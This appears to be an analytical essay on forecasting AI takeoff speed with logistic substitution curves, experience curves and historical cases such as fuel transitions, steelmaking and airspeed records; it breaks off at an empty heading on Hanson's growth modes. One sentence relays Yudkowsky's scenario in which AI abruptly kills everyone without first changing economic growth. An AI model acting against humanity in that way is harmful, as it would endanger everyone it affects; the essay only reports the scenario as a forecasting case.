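# Modelling AI takeoff speed with logistic substitution and experience-curve data

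## The question and the three kinds of curve

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with limited effects to AI that transforms research or the economy. Its speed is how much calendar time the transition takes, and writers have considered everything from minutes to centuries. Forecasters have long used two simple models for other technologies. The logistic, or S-shaped, curve describes how a new technology replaces an old one, and the experience curve describes how unit costs fall as cumulative production grows. If AI follows such curves, data on fuels, vehicles and manufactured goods might put lower and upper bounds on how long takeoff could take. Whether they do depends on how people define takeoff and which quantity a given curve describes.

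### Capability and absorption

AI systems can become more capable without the economy making much use of them, at least for a time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, separates three stages. First, a system with some new ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Firms then build it into products and workflows. Measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or national security come last.

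The gaps can be long. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will repeat this, because software spreads almost at once through cloud services and capable AI might help deploy itself. But the distinction already explains some disagreements about dates. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people do) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

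### Three measures of takeoff speed

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time, asking how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 6*, give his three classes: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom modelled the rate of change in intelligence as the effort applied to improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely because effort would rise steeply once AI did much of the work itself, but Grace was not persuaded. A more basic difficulty for fitting a curve is that intelligence has no agreed unit.

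Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to look at world output instead. His definition, which the research group AI Impacts quotes in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside modern experience. The definition compares two successive doublings and sets no minimum length for the takeoff as a whole. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people use "slow" to mean smooth, when a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time.

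Arithmetic from the discussion of another LessWrong post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, illustrates the difference between slow and fast takeoff. Suppose AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output equals human output, because the sum then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI produced about 1% as much as humans, so total output roughly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans. There would be no four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff would count as fast.

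World output is convenient because statisticians already estimate it, but it can fail to show a takeoff at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, objected that in his main scenario growth stays near 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, which would mean output never doubles within a single year.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered measuring the years between 5% and 30% annual growth. He did not make this his main measure because bottlenecks could delay or limit AI's effect on output. His main measure instead tracks what AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. It is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations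 would profit from making the necessary changes to their workflows and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does those tasks.

Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. One success such as automated driving might account for 5%, and at 50% AI could already be transforming the economy. World output is around $100 trillion a year and half of it pays for labour, so he values the 20% at about $10 trillion a year. His simulation, in which AI speeds up AI research, gave a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5 years.

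Davidson guessed that Bostrom's interval, from human-level AI to superintelligence, would take less than a year. That interval starts where Davidson's own takeoff interval ends, but the two are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues describe Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level to substantially superhuman AI, which is Bostrom's interval.

### The logistic curve and the takeover time

The logistic curve goes back to Pierre-François Verhulst, who worked on forecasts of the French population in the 1830s. It has since served for epidemics, smartphones and power stations, among much else. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) presents it in the usual way, with two parameters, a growth rate and a capacity that limits growth. Call the growing quantity N, the growth rate k and the ceiling L. Then

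dN/dt = kN(1 − N/L)

While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and N grows almost exponentially at the rate k. As N approaches L the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. The solution is

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the inflection point, the date at which N reaches half its ceiling and grows fastest.

For competing technologies, the equation has a plausible mechanism. Mercure (2012), in *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes*, reasons that a technology gains share in proportion to both its own share, since a bigger industry can build more, and its rival's share, since openings arise when the rival's units wear out. With only two technologies, the rival's share is one minus the newcomer's, which gives the logistic equation. With more than two, there is no general solution, and a clean S-curve is a special case.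 The time constant in Mercure's theory is also specific to a pair of technologies, so the speed at which petrol cars displaced horses can't be used to predict how fast something else will displace cars.

Forecasters usually summarise the length of a logistic transition by its takeover time, the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. To derive it, write f for the fraction N/L and rearrange the solution:

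f / (1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀))

The left side is the ratio of new to old, and it grows exponentially from beginning to end, even while the share itself levels off. At 10% the ratio is 1/9. At 90% it is 9, which is 81 times as large. An 81-fold rise at the rate k takes

takeover time = ln(81)/k ≈ 4.4/k

Early on, the quantity doubles every ln(2)/k, or about 0.69/k, so the takeover time is ln(81)/ln(2) ≈ 6.3 early doubling times, whatever the value of k.

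Suppose a new technology has 1% of a market, its share is doubling about every two years, and it will eventually take the whole market. Then k is about 0.35 per year and the takeover time is 12.7 years. The technology reaches 10% after 6.9 years, 50% after 13.3 and 90% after 19.6. A forecaster who kept doubling the share would predict 100% after 13.3 years, when the logistic curve has reached only 50%.

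The 10% and 90% marks are a convention. Levinson, in *The 'b's' Knees* (2026), showed that several other rules for dating the stages of a logistic curve amount to choosing a different pair of percentages. One of them, based on the curve's third derivative, measures from about 21% to 79%. In the example, those marks would give a takeover time of 7.6 years instead of 12.7 for the same transition, so takeover times from different studies are comparable only if they use the same marks.

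### The experience curve

An experience curve relates the cost of a unit to the number of units that producers have ever made. Each doubling of that cumulative total cuts the cost by a fixed percentage:

C(x) = C₁ x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of x cuts cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b). When b is 0.32, the cut is 20%, and ten doublings reduce cost to about 11% of its starting level.

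The experience-curve formula does not include time. An industry that doubles its cumulative production every year completes ten doublings in a decade, while one that doubles it every five years takes fifty years to reach the same cost. A forecaster therefore needs a separate forecast of production to get a date from the curve.

### Share, cost and performance

Both formulas can be used whatever the numbers measure, which can lead to many errors when people apply them to AI. A curve may describe a share, a cost or an open-ended level of performance.

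A share, whether of a market or of a set of tasks, cannot exceed 100%, so a forecaster knows its upper limit before collecting any data. The actual ceiling may be lower, since a technology may settle at 60% of its market. Davidson also concedes that the set of tasks in the economy is not fixed, because new ones appear and AI will contribute to that. Still, his measure is a share, so the logistic curve at least makes sense for it.

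A cost falls towards a floor, and few forecasters can say where the floor lies. A falling cost may give firms a reason to adopt AI, but the transition depends on what share of them adopt it and how soon.

Performance measures, such as aircraft speed and calculations per second, have no natural upper limit. Neither does world output, the basis of Christiano's measure, or intelligence, which Bostrom uses. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to any of these must estimate the ceiling from the data, along with the curve's other parameters. While the quantity is still far below its ceiling, the data barely constrain that estimate. In the logistic solution, doubling the assumed ceiling leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged and delays the inflection point by one early doubling time. A tenfold uncertainty in the ceiling therefore makes the timing of the inflection point uncertain by 3.3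 doubling times.

AI research has a current example in the time-horizon data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR fitted an exponential to its results, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compared that with a sigmoid (S-curve). The sigmoid fitted the existing data more closely, but it also had more parameters, which makes a close fit easier to get. Beyond the data, the exponential kept steepening, while the sigmoid flattened in the near future. The definition of a time horizon does not determine the length at which it should stop growing.

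Researchers can define a maximum for performance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, puts capability on a scale from 0, an "Automated Coder", to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its calibration, a full-speed takeoff from 0 to 1 lasts 18 months. The value 1 is only a chosen endpoint, and progress in the model accelerates all the way to it, so the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. On a logistic curve, the two halves of the rise would take equal time.

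### What would count as a bound

A bound on takeoff speed is a claim that the transition cannot be faster, or cannot be slower, than some figure, which is much stronger than a forecast. The first and ninety-ninth percentiles of Davidson's simulation are 0.3 and 28 years, but these describe probabilities under his assumptions and do not rule out a shorter or longer transition.

Energy and transport offer better examples, because equipment wears out at a known pace. In Mercure's theory, the old technology's units retire at a rate of 1/τ per year, where τ is their working life, and owners never scrap them early. Substitution is fastest when a new unit replaces every old one that retires. If demand is also constant, the old technology's share decays exponentially and takes ln(9) × τ, or about 2.2 working lives, to fall from 90% to 10%. For machines that last 15 years, this is 33 years. Subsidies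 cannot shorten that time unless owners start scrapping working machines. AI has no obvious equivalent of τ, since a firm can replace one model with another overnight. The other limit in Mercure's theory, the rate at which an industry can expand its own capacity to build, may be more relevant, since AI also needs chips and data centres.

Without a physical limit of this kind, a bound has to come from fitted curves and past cases. This requires a variable with measurements over time and a ceiling known independently of the fit. Existing measures of takeoff tend to meet only one of these requirements. World output has a long statistical record but no ceiling. Davidson's share of cognitive tasks has a ceiling, but he says it will be hard in practice to measure what percentage of tasks AI can perform.

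The parameters must also stay constant. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of road transport and climate policy, notes that even with just two technologies, determining the timescale of a transition requires data from beyond the inflection point, when the transition is already half over. AI systems that speed up AI research would also change the growth rate during the transition, so a value of k fitted to the early years would be of little use for predicting the later ones.

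The remaining requirement is a relevant set of past cases. For Christiano's measure, AI Impacts searched historical estimates of world output for any doubling in n years with no earlier doubling in 4n years, and found two apparent examples. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this test, all growth since then has been slow, including the Industrial Revolution. Five thousand years without an exception do not establish a speed limit, because the early records are sparse and no economy in the sample contained machines that could do research. The older exception also coincides with the beginning of agriculture, which is arguably a closer precedent for transformative AI than any of the slow cases.

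## How one energy source replaces another

The logistic model has its longest forecasting record in energy. In the 1970s researchers in Austria used it to project the world's mix of fuels half a century ahead, and most of that half-century is now over. They took the model from two researchers at General Electric. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, started from three assumptions. Many technical advances are a competition between two ways of meeting the same need. Once the new way has a few per cent of the market, it goes on to take all of it. And the proportional growth of its share depends on how much of the market the old way still holds. If f is the new technology's share, the last assumption reads

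(1/f) × df/dt = 2α(1 − f)

and its solution is

f / (1 − f) = exp(2α(t − t₀))

This is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate k of 2α and a takeover time of about 2.2/α. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(f/(1 − f)) = 2α(t − t₀). Statisticians call the left side the logit of f. Plotted against time on a logit scale, the S-curve becomes a straight line, and the step from 1% to 10% is about as tall as the step from 50% to 92%.

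Two points are enough to draw a straight line, so a forecaster can project a substitution from very little data. The scale also makes errors near the halfway mark hard to see. On a chart that runs from 1% to 99%, an error there of five percentage points moves a plotted point by only about 2% of the chart's height.

### Seventeen substitutions

Fisher and Pry fitted their curve to 17 substitutions, mostly of materials and industrial processes. They measured time in units of each case's takeover time to plot every case on one graph, and the points fell close to a single curve. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reprinted their figures and noted that the main outliers came from synthetic rubber, which had a large push during the Second World War. The table gives some of the cases, and its last column adds half the takeover time to the midpoint.

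| New technology and old | Takeover time (years) | Year of 50% share | Year of 90% share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 | 1985 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 | 1928 |
| Sulfate for tree-tapped turpentine | 42 | 1959 | 1980 |
| Titanium dioxide for lead and zinc pigments | 26 | 1949 | 1962 |
| Plastic for other pleasure-boat hulls | 20 | 1966 | 1976 |
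| Plastic for metal in cars | 16 | 1981 | 1989 |
| Basic oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 | 1973 |

None of the 17 substitutions had a longer takeover time than synthetic rubber's replacement of natural rubber. Synthetic detergents replaced soap in the United States and Japan faster than basic oxygen furnaces replaced open hearths.

At least seven of these 17 takeover times are partly forecasts, because the substitutions had not reached 90% when the paper came out. Their figures assume that the fitted curve would continue to hold. Plastic, for example, was forecast to reach half of its market in cars in 1981, but carmakers still build mostly in metal.

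### Several fuels at once

Cesare Marchetti, an Italian nuclear physicist, applied the model to energy at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. He hypothesised that wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power are technologies competing for one market. Fisher and Pry's equation covers only two competitors, and separately fitted logistic curves for four or five fuels will not add up to 100%. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) handles this by letting one fuel at a time depart from its curve. Each fuel grows logistically, passes through a saturation phase that is not logistic, and then declines logistically.

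1. Put the fuels in order of entry. For each one, fit a straight line to the logit of its share over the years in which it was steadily rising or falling.
2. Find the oldest fuel whose share is still growing. Read the shares of all the others off their lines, and give this fuel whatever remains of the 100%.
3. Follow the logit of that remainder as it flattens, peaks and turns down. When the ratio of its curvature to its slope reaches a minimum, end the saturation phase and let the fuel decline along a straight line from there.
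4. Give the remainder to the next-oldest fuel and repeat.

Suppose wood has fallen to 5% of the market and coal to 30%, while gas has climbed to 15% and nuclear power to 1%, leaving 49% for oil. A decade later, the model might put wood at 3%, coal and gas at 22% each and nuclear at 2%, which leaves 51% for oil. After another decade, with wood at 2%, coal at 15%, gas at 31% and nuclear at 4%, oil is down to 48%. Oil peaks entirely because gas and nuclear grow. In this model, newer fuels don't affect the shares of fuels already in decline, so a faster nuclear programme takes market share mainly from gas and hardly any from coal.

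Marchetti and Nakicenovic used world statistics from 1860 to 1974. Wood's share declines throughout. Coal takes the remainder at first, while oil and gas grow, then oil takes it, and later gas. Coal, oil and gas all rose at nearly the same rate, a rate of about 100 years from 1% to 50% of the market. On a logistic curve, that corresponds to a takeover time of 96 years. This figure describes the slope of the curve, since no fuel went from 10% to 90%. Each one peaked at 60% to 70% or less before its successors reduced its share.

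The two youngest sources had too little history to fit a curve. Nuclear power had only about 2% of the market in 1977, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic set its slope from existing plants and official construction plans. They chose a 6% share for 2000, which they considered prudent, and tried 10% as an alternative. They also added "Solfus", a hypothetical solar or fusion source that would enter in 2000 and grow as fast as the earlier fuels had.

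Their best evidence was a hindcast, in which they fitted the curves only to data from 1900 to 1920 and ran them forward to 1970. The curves followed the actual shares closely through a depression and a world war. The largest error they reported was about seven percentage points, for gas, which had only 2% of the market in 1920. Peterka mentions that Marchetti had similar success with the United States, using trends from before 1940 to match oil's share to within one percentage point up to 1970.

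That is an impressive result for so few parameters, but the test was not blind. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had based their rules for handling several fuels on cases they already knew. They also knew which four fuels would matter up to 1970, and no important new fuel arrived in that time.

### The forecast and the outcome

Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected coal to be phased out fairly rapidly and gas to dominate for fifty years. They expected geothermal, solar and fusion power to remain negligible over the same period, because new sources take so long to grow. In West Germany, oil would virtually disappear as a primary source by 2000. They did not think the oil price rises of 1973 would alter these trends, since earlier price changes hadn't, and wrote that the system behaved as if it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". In *Toward a New Energy History*, the historians Gross and Needham (2026)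 call the resulting chart one of the most iconic pictures in their field, and say it presents transitions as regular and free of outside forces such as politics.

Coal still supplied nearly 29% of the world's commercial energy in 2008, and gas about 24%, according to *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion*, an essay published that year by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil. He notes that forecasters in the early 1980s had predicted more than twice that share for gas. In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Modis (2024) redrew a 1987 version of Marchetti's chart with data up to 2020. Coal and gas had begun to leave their lines in the mid-1960s and then moved further away, while oil kept to its line until the last fifteen years or so. Nuclear power's share peaked, though on the chart it was meant to keep rising for decades. Modis's new curves, fitted to data up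 to 2020, project 27% for coal in 2022, 25% for gas and 4% for nuclear, which would leave nuclear below even the prudent figure for 2000.

In the 2008 essay, Smil says the forecasts failed because forecasters ignored how slowly energy systems change. This explanation fits his other examples, such as breeder reactors and fuel-cell cars, which had barely appeared. It fits Marchetti and Nakicenovic less well, because they had built a century-long time scale into their curves. They wrongly expected the slow change to continue at a steady rate.

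Smil's earlier argument, from 2000, is more relevant. According to Modis, Smil held that Marchetti was wrong to think nobody could influence the energy system, because many forces began to reshape it after 1973. The dates are disputed, however. Modis sees the first departures from the pattern in the mid-1960s, while Devezas and colleagues, writing in 2008, described a pattern that broke and went flat from the mid-1980s. If Modis is right, the 1973 oil shock cannot have started the departures, and they would have begun within the data that Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted. Marchetti and Nakicenovic judged that fit to be perfect.

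In *There has never been a true 'transition' away from coal, oil*, the French historian Fressoz rejects the idea of substitution altogether, arguing that societies have added new sources of energy on top of old ones. Smil's essay supports him on coal. The version reprinted as Energy Skeptic's *A transition from fossil fuels to renewables could take a century* puts coal output in 2008 at twice the 1973 level. This is compatible with a model of shares, since a fuel may lose share in a growing market while people burn more of it.

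Fressoz's figure for wood is harder to reconcile with Marchetti and Nakicenovic's chart. He writes that in 2024 wood still produced twice as much energy as nuclear power. If nuclear has about 4% of the market, wood must have roughly 7% or 8%, depending on how it is counted. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had no figures for wood after 1950 and assumed the amount was too small to matter. But wood, the fuel at the start of their chart, is still in the market.

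Supporters of the model at first dismissed the departures as temporary. Modis, who has spent much of his career forecasting with logistic curves, accepts that the 1987 picture is no longer valid but thinks regrouping the fuels can save the method. He starts his analysis in 1965 and combines coal and oil into one group and wind, solar, geothermal and biomass into another. Four of his five groups then follow roughly straight lines, and he forecasts that gas, renewables, and coal and oil combined will each have a share of about 30% by 2050. He argues that coal and oil belong together because both pollute heavily and face growing public concern.

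Devezas and colleagues had instead grouped oil with gas, because companies extract and transport the two in similar ways, but that restored the straight lines only up to the mid-1970s. Both groupings sound reasonable, but both came after the original lines had failed. A forecaster who can redefine the competitors until the lines are straight has much weaker evidence than one who chose the competitors in advance. Modis also draws his lines for nuclear and for coal plus oil from only the 2012 to 2020 data, and extends them for thirty years.

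Logistic substitution models can give very different forecasts. The survey *Energy Forecasts* describes one that Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka fitted to world energy in 1996. They expected nuclear power to have about 30% of the market in 2050 and coal about 5%, while Modis's curves give nuclear 4% and coal 15%.

According to Modis, Fisher and Pry allowed for such failures, warning that some substitutions stop short because part of the market is "locked". That may well describe coal, but a forecaster would need to know the size of the locked part beforehand and can't infer it from the fitted slope.

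### Why the slope might stay constant

Peterka, who also worked at IIASA, wanted a reason for the straight lines. He assumed that an established industry pays for new plant out of its own profits. Let P be its production, p the price of the product, c the cost of producing one unit and a the investment needed to add one unit of yearly production. Then

a × dP/dt = P(p − c)

so production grows at the proportional rate (p − c)/a. Now take an old technology with cost c₁ and a new one with cost c₂, and let both need the same investment a. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives

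d/dt ln(P₂/P₁) = (c₁ − c₂)/a

The price no longer appears in the equation. The ratio of outputs P₂/P₁ is also the ratio of market shares, so the left side is the slope of Fisher and Pry's line. This slope equals the new technology's cost advantage divided by the investment per unit. If a unit of yearly output needs $200 of plant and the new technology saves $10 on each unit, the slope is 0.05 per year and the takeover time is 88 years. If it saves $40, the takeover time is 22 years.

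The line is therefore straight only while the ratio of the cost advantage to the investment stays constant. Brief fluctuations hardly matter, because the share depends on the average ratio over the whole period, but a lasting change bends the line. Experience usually lowers both running and investment costs as an industry grows. Peterka thought it realistic that the ratio would stay constant anyway, at least once the technology was well established, but he offered no data on this. Differences in investment between the two technologies mattered less. When he assumed that one needed up to twice as much as the other, the line stayed nearly straight for most of the takeover.

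His equation also gives a reason to doubt that the forecast could leave out energy prices. A lasting rise in the price of oil relative to coal changes the cost gap between them, which changes the slope. Marchetti and Nakicenovic suggested that other fuels' prices soon catch up after a shock, which would restore the old gap, but they called this a hypothesis that needed more study.

Outside money also causes bends. Peterka assumed that it averages out to zero for an established technology, but a young one depends on it. Marchetti and Nakicenovic observed that new energy sources often grow unusually fast at first, funded by what they called an "investment in faith", and slow down at a share of 2% or 3%. Gas sometimes kept up its early pace until it reached 10%. A slope measured before this slowdown will make the takeover look too short. AI companies still rely heavily on outside investors,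 so the same caution applies to their early sales growth.

Peterka's version can give a different forecast from the cascade even on the same data. In his model the ratio between any two fuels follows its own straight line, and for oil and gas he found the line was almost horizontal. Taken literally, this means gas would never overtake oil. Marchetti and Nakicenovic predicted that gas would dominate the next fifty years. In 2008 oil's share was still up to 1.5 times that of gas, so Peterka's model did better on this point.

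The physicist Bernard Spinrad objected to the starting equation in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution* (1979). In nearly every capital-heavy industry, the price exceeds the running costs of all the competing technologies, so the equation makes even uneconomic ones grow exponentially. He also thought that an industry which finances exactly its own expansion, with no capital flowing in or out, resembles central planning more than a market. In *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters* (1980), he worked out two versions for market economies, which have the same mathematical form as Peterka's but a different slope. If the industry as a whole stops growing, market shares freeze in Spinrad's versions, while in Peterka's the technologies with low running costs spread very quickly. These theories disagree on what would speed up a substitution, but they all produce S-curves, so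 a good fit to an S-curve is no evidence for any particular one.

Spinrad also asked why investors do not put all their money into the best technology at once. He answered that it is safer to build what others have built before, so a technology attracts investment in proportion to how common it already is. On that view, the S-curve starts slowly because of a lack of confidence, and buyers who trusted a new technology from the start could adopt it much faster.

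### Takeover times as limits

Takeover times in the cases so far range from about ten years, for steelmaking and detergents, to about a century, for the world's fuels. Davidson's median estimate for AI takeoff, 2.9 years, is well below the 10.5 years for the steel furnaces. But his estimate is of what AI could readily do, while the takeover times are based on what buyers had adopted, so a takeoff of that length would not contradict them. Peterka's equation also sets no minimum takeover time. A large enough cost advantage, or a small enough investment per unit, makes the takeover arbitrarily short unless something else limits it, such as how fast an industry can build.

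The time one energy source takes to replace another also depends on the size of the market. Oil took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world's energy, but only about 25 years in postwar West Germany and around 50 in France. A lower limit taken from world data would therefore have been four times too long for West Germany. Part of the reason for the difference is that countries start at different times, and adding them together stretches the curve. Marchetti and Nakicenovic cite an earlier example from American farming, where hybrid corn replaced traditional seed along similar curves in each state, but with different starting dates and durations.

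Collections of past cases also tend to leave out the failures. Fisher and Pry proposed that a technology with a few per cent of the market will go on to take all of it, but this rule is hard to test on a list of technologies that did so or looked set to. Nuclear power passed the few-per-cent mark and then stalled. Similarly, in the more recent *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) compiled 120 histories of technologies over several centuries but kept only those that covered a complete S-curve, and he discusses nuclear energy separately as a case of outside disruption. He also found that growth is systematically asymmetric, so the symmetric logistic curve is not the best description even of the successes.

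Leaving out unfinished cases most distorts estimates of the longest time a transition can take. A substitution that stalls permanently has no takeover time, and a slow one is missing from the sample until it finishes. The omission can also make transitions appear to be getting faster when they are not. A sample of completed substitutions collected in 2026 can include technologies that entered the market in 1896 and took a century, but any that entered in 1996 must have taken thirty years or less. The fastest cases are less likely to be missing, but the next case may still be faster than the fastest of 17, or of 120.

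These models also take the arrival of a new technology as given. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978), in a summary of the same project, state that the model "cannot forecast the birth of a new technology". The summary includes a second theory, by F. Fleck, who treated adoption as many small decisions that spread rather like flu, but its key parameters have to be measured from a substitution already in progress. Even an assumed entry date can change a lot. The 1979 report had solfus entering in 2000, while Marchetti's 1987 chart had it reaching 1% only in the mid-2020s. On Modis's curves, solar power alone had probably passed 2% by 2022.

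An unforeseen new source does little harm to a world energy forecast for several decades, because at the historical rate a source with 1% of the market needs fifty years to reach 9%. At the rate oil spread in West Germany, it would need about twelve years. Marchetti and Nakicenovic therefore advised more caution where substitution is quick. If AI replaced older ways of working with a takeover time of five years, a newcomer with 1% of the market would reach 9% in under three years, and a forecast that had left it out would soon be wrong.

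## Successive S-curves in aircraft speed, computing and world growth

Unlike a new fuel, which can only take market share from older ones, a new kind of aircraft engine can start an S-curve with a higher ceiling, so the speed record can keep rising after every older kind has levelled off. Long exponential trends may therefore consist of many S-curves, and several writers have extended this idea from machines to all of history.

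### Aircraft speed

The first official air speed record, set in 1906, was 26 mph. Propeller aircraft raised it tenfold by 1923, to 267 mph, but took until 1939 to reach 469 mph. A piston-engined racer flew at 532 mph in 2017, a gain of only 13% in 78 years. Jets took over the official record in 1945 at 606 mph and reached 2,070 mph in 1965. The SR-71, an American spy plane, raised the record by 6% in 1976, to 2,193 mph, which is still the record for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines.

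The levelling-off within each generation is easier to see than the change from one to the next. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* identifies only one jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set that record in 1956. The jump was worth 19 years, and average growth then rose from 16 to 129 mph a year. But jets had already held the record for ten years. Their arrival had added 137 mph in six and a half years, only a little more than the usual pace, so someone watching the record for a sudden jump would have missed the new engine. Wartime secrecy also hid some progress. A German rocket plane reached 624 mph in 1941, and the official record didn't pass that until 1947.

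The overall trend slowed before it stopped. The speed record doubled about every 8 years between 1906 and 1939 and about every 17 years between 1939 and 1976, and it has not changed in the fifty years since. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post about AI forecasts, gives two reasons why the record stopped rising. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and there was no economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The second reason is more convincing. The rocket-powered X-15 had flown at 4,519 mph in 1967, and in 2004 an uncrewed NASA craft reached 6,755 mph with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic. Engineers knew how to go faster, but nobody wanted to pay for a crewed jet that did, so an estimate of the ceiling from physics alone would have been too high.

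### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Suppose that a new method arrives every τ years and that its ceiling is R times as high as the last one's. Number the methods n, and let each follow a logistic curve with the growth rate k. Total performance is then

P(t) = Σ L₀Rⁿ / (1 + e^(−k(t − nτ)))

where the sum runs over all methods, past and future. After τ years, every method has reached the stage its predecessor was at before, but with a ceiling R times as high. Therefore

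P(t + τ) = R × P(t)

Performance grows by a factor of R every τ years, which is an average growth rate of

g = ln(R)/τ

with a ripple around the trend that repeats every τ years. If each method is ten times as good as the last and one arrives every 20 years, g is 0.115 per year and performance doubles every six years. A hundredfold improvement every 40 years gives the same trend.

The growth rate of the individual methods, k, does not appear in the result. It must be larger than g for the sum to be finite, but otherwise it only affects the size of the ripple. The methods don't have to follow logistic curves, as long as they all follow the same shape. The argument also works if P is the performance of the best method, as in a speed record, instead of the sum. One model of AI capability multiplies S-curves instead of adding them, which requires different arithmetic.

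A forecaster who fits a curve to one method learns its k and perhaps its ceiling, but can't tell from them when the next method will arrive or how much it will add. The long-run trend depends entirely on those two things. If the next method takes 40 years to arrive instead of 20, average growth until then is half as fast. If it never arrives, performance levels off, as airspeed did.

Computing is the usual example of a series that kept going. The inventor Ray Kurzweil charted calculations per second per $1,000 across five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. They cover about a century, or roughly 20 years each. To keep doubling every two years, each technology must raise the ceiling on performance per dollar about a thousandfold. By comparison, the fastest jet is only about four times as fast as the fastest piston-engined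 plane. The computing measure also includes falling prices as well as rising performance.

Kurzweil generalised from computing to a "law of accelerating returns". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes this law as a cascade of S-curves, in which individual technologies level off but each new curve is steeper than those before. Steeper curves alone do not show that the growth rate is rising. A logistic curve with ceiling L and rate constant k has a maximum slope of kL/4, so if k stays the same and each ceiling is R times the last, each curve is R times as steep, even if the overall trend is an ordinary exponential. For the growth rate to rise, new methods must arrive more often or raise the ceiling by a larger factor each time.

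### Do individual technologies follow S-curves?

In a 2005 study of 14 technologies, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance had long plateaus broken by sudden jumps, rather than the single smooth S-curve that the theory predicted. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested how well several models could forecast such progress. They recorded the best performance of any commercial product each year for 25 technologies in six markets, using measures such as lumens per watt for lamps and bytes per square inch for computer memory. They fitted the models to all but the last five years of data and compared the forecasts for those years with actual performance.

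The median error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.45 for an exponential curve and 0.27 for a logistic one. An error of 0.27 means the forecast was off by about 30%. Assuming that performance would not change did slightly better, at 0.24. The researchers' own "Step And Wait" model, which forecasts the size of the next jump and the wait before it, did best, at 0.20. When they added information such as the year of introduction and the number of rival technologies, its error fell to 0.13, while the logistic model's rose to 0.31. The logistic model was still the most accurate for five of the 25 technologies.

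Five years is a short test, though. According to the Step And Wait model, the typical wait between improvements ranged from just over a year for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs, so "no change" is a good forecast for a light bulb over five years but could be a terrible one over thirty. The results are a reason to distrust a logistic fit to one technology, but they aren't evidence against an exponential trend across many, since a series of steps can also produce an exponential trend.

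The succession is also less orderly than in the derivation. LCD screens overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001. Sood and colleagues found that newer technologies improved faster, with a correlation of over 0.6 between growth rate and calendar time. This appears to support Kurzweil, but the pattern varies by market. In lighting, the growth rate rose from 0.01 per year for incandescent bulbs to 0.09 for LEDs. In computer memory, magnetic storage, which dates from 1937, improved faster than any of its four newer rivals. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from comparing old lamps with new digital equipment.

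### Hanson's growth modes

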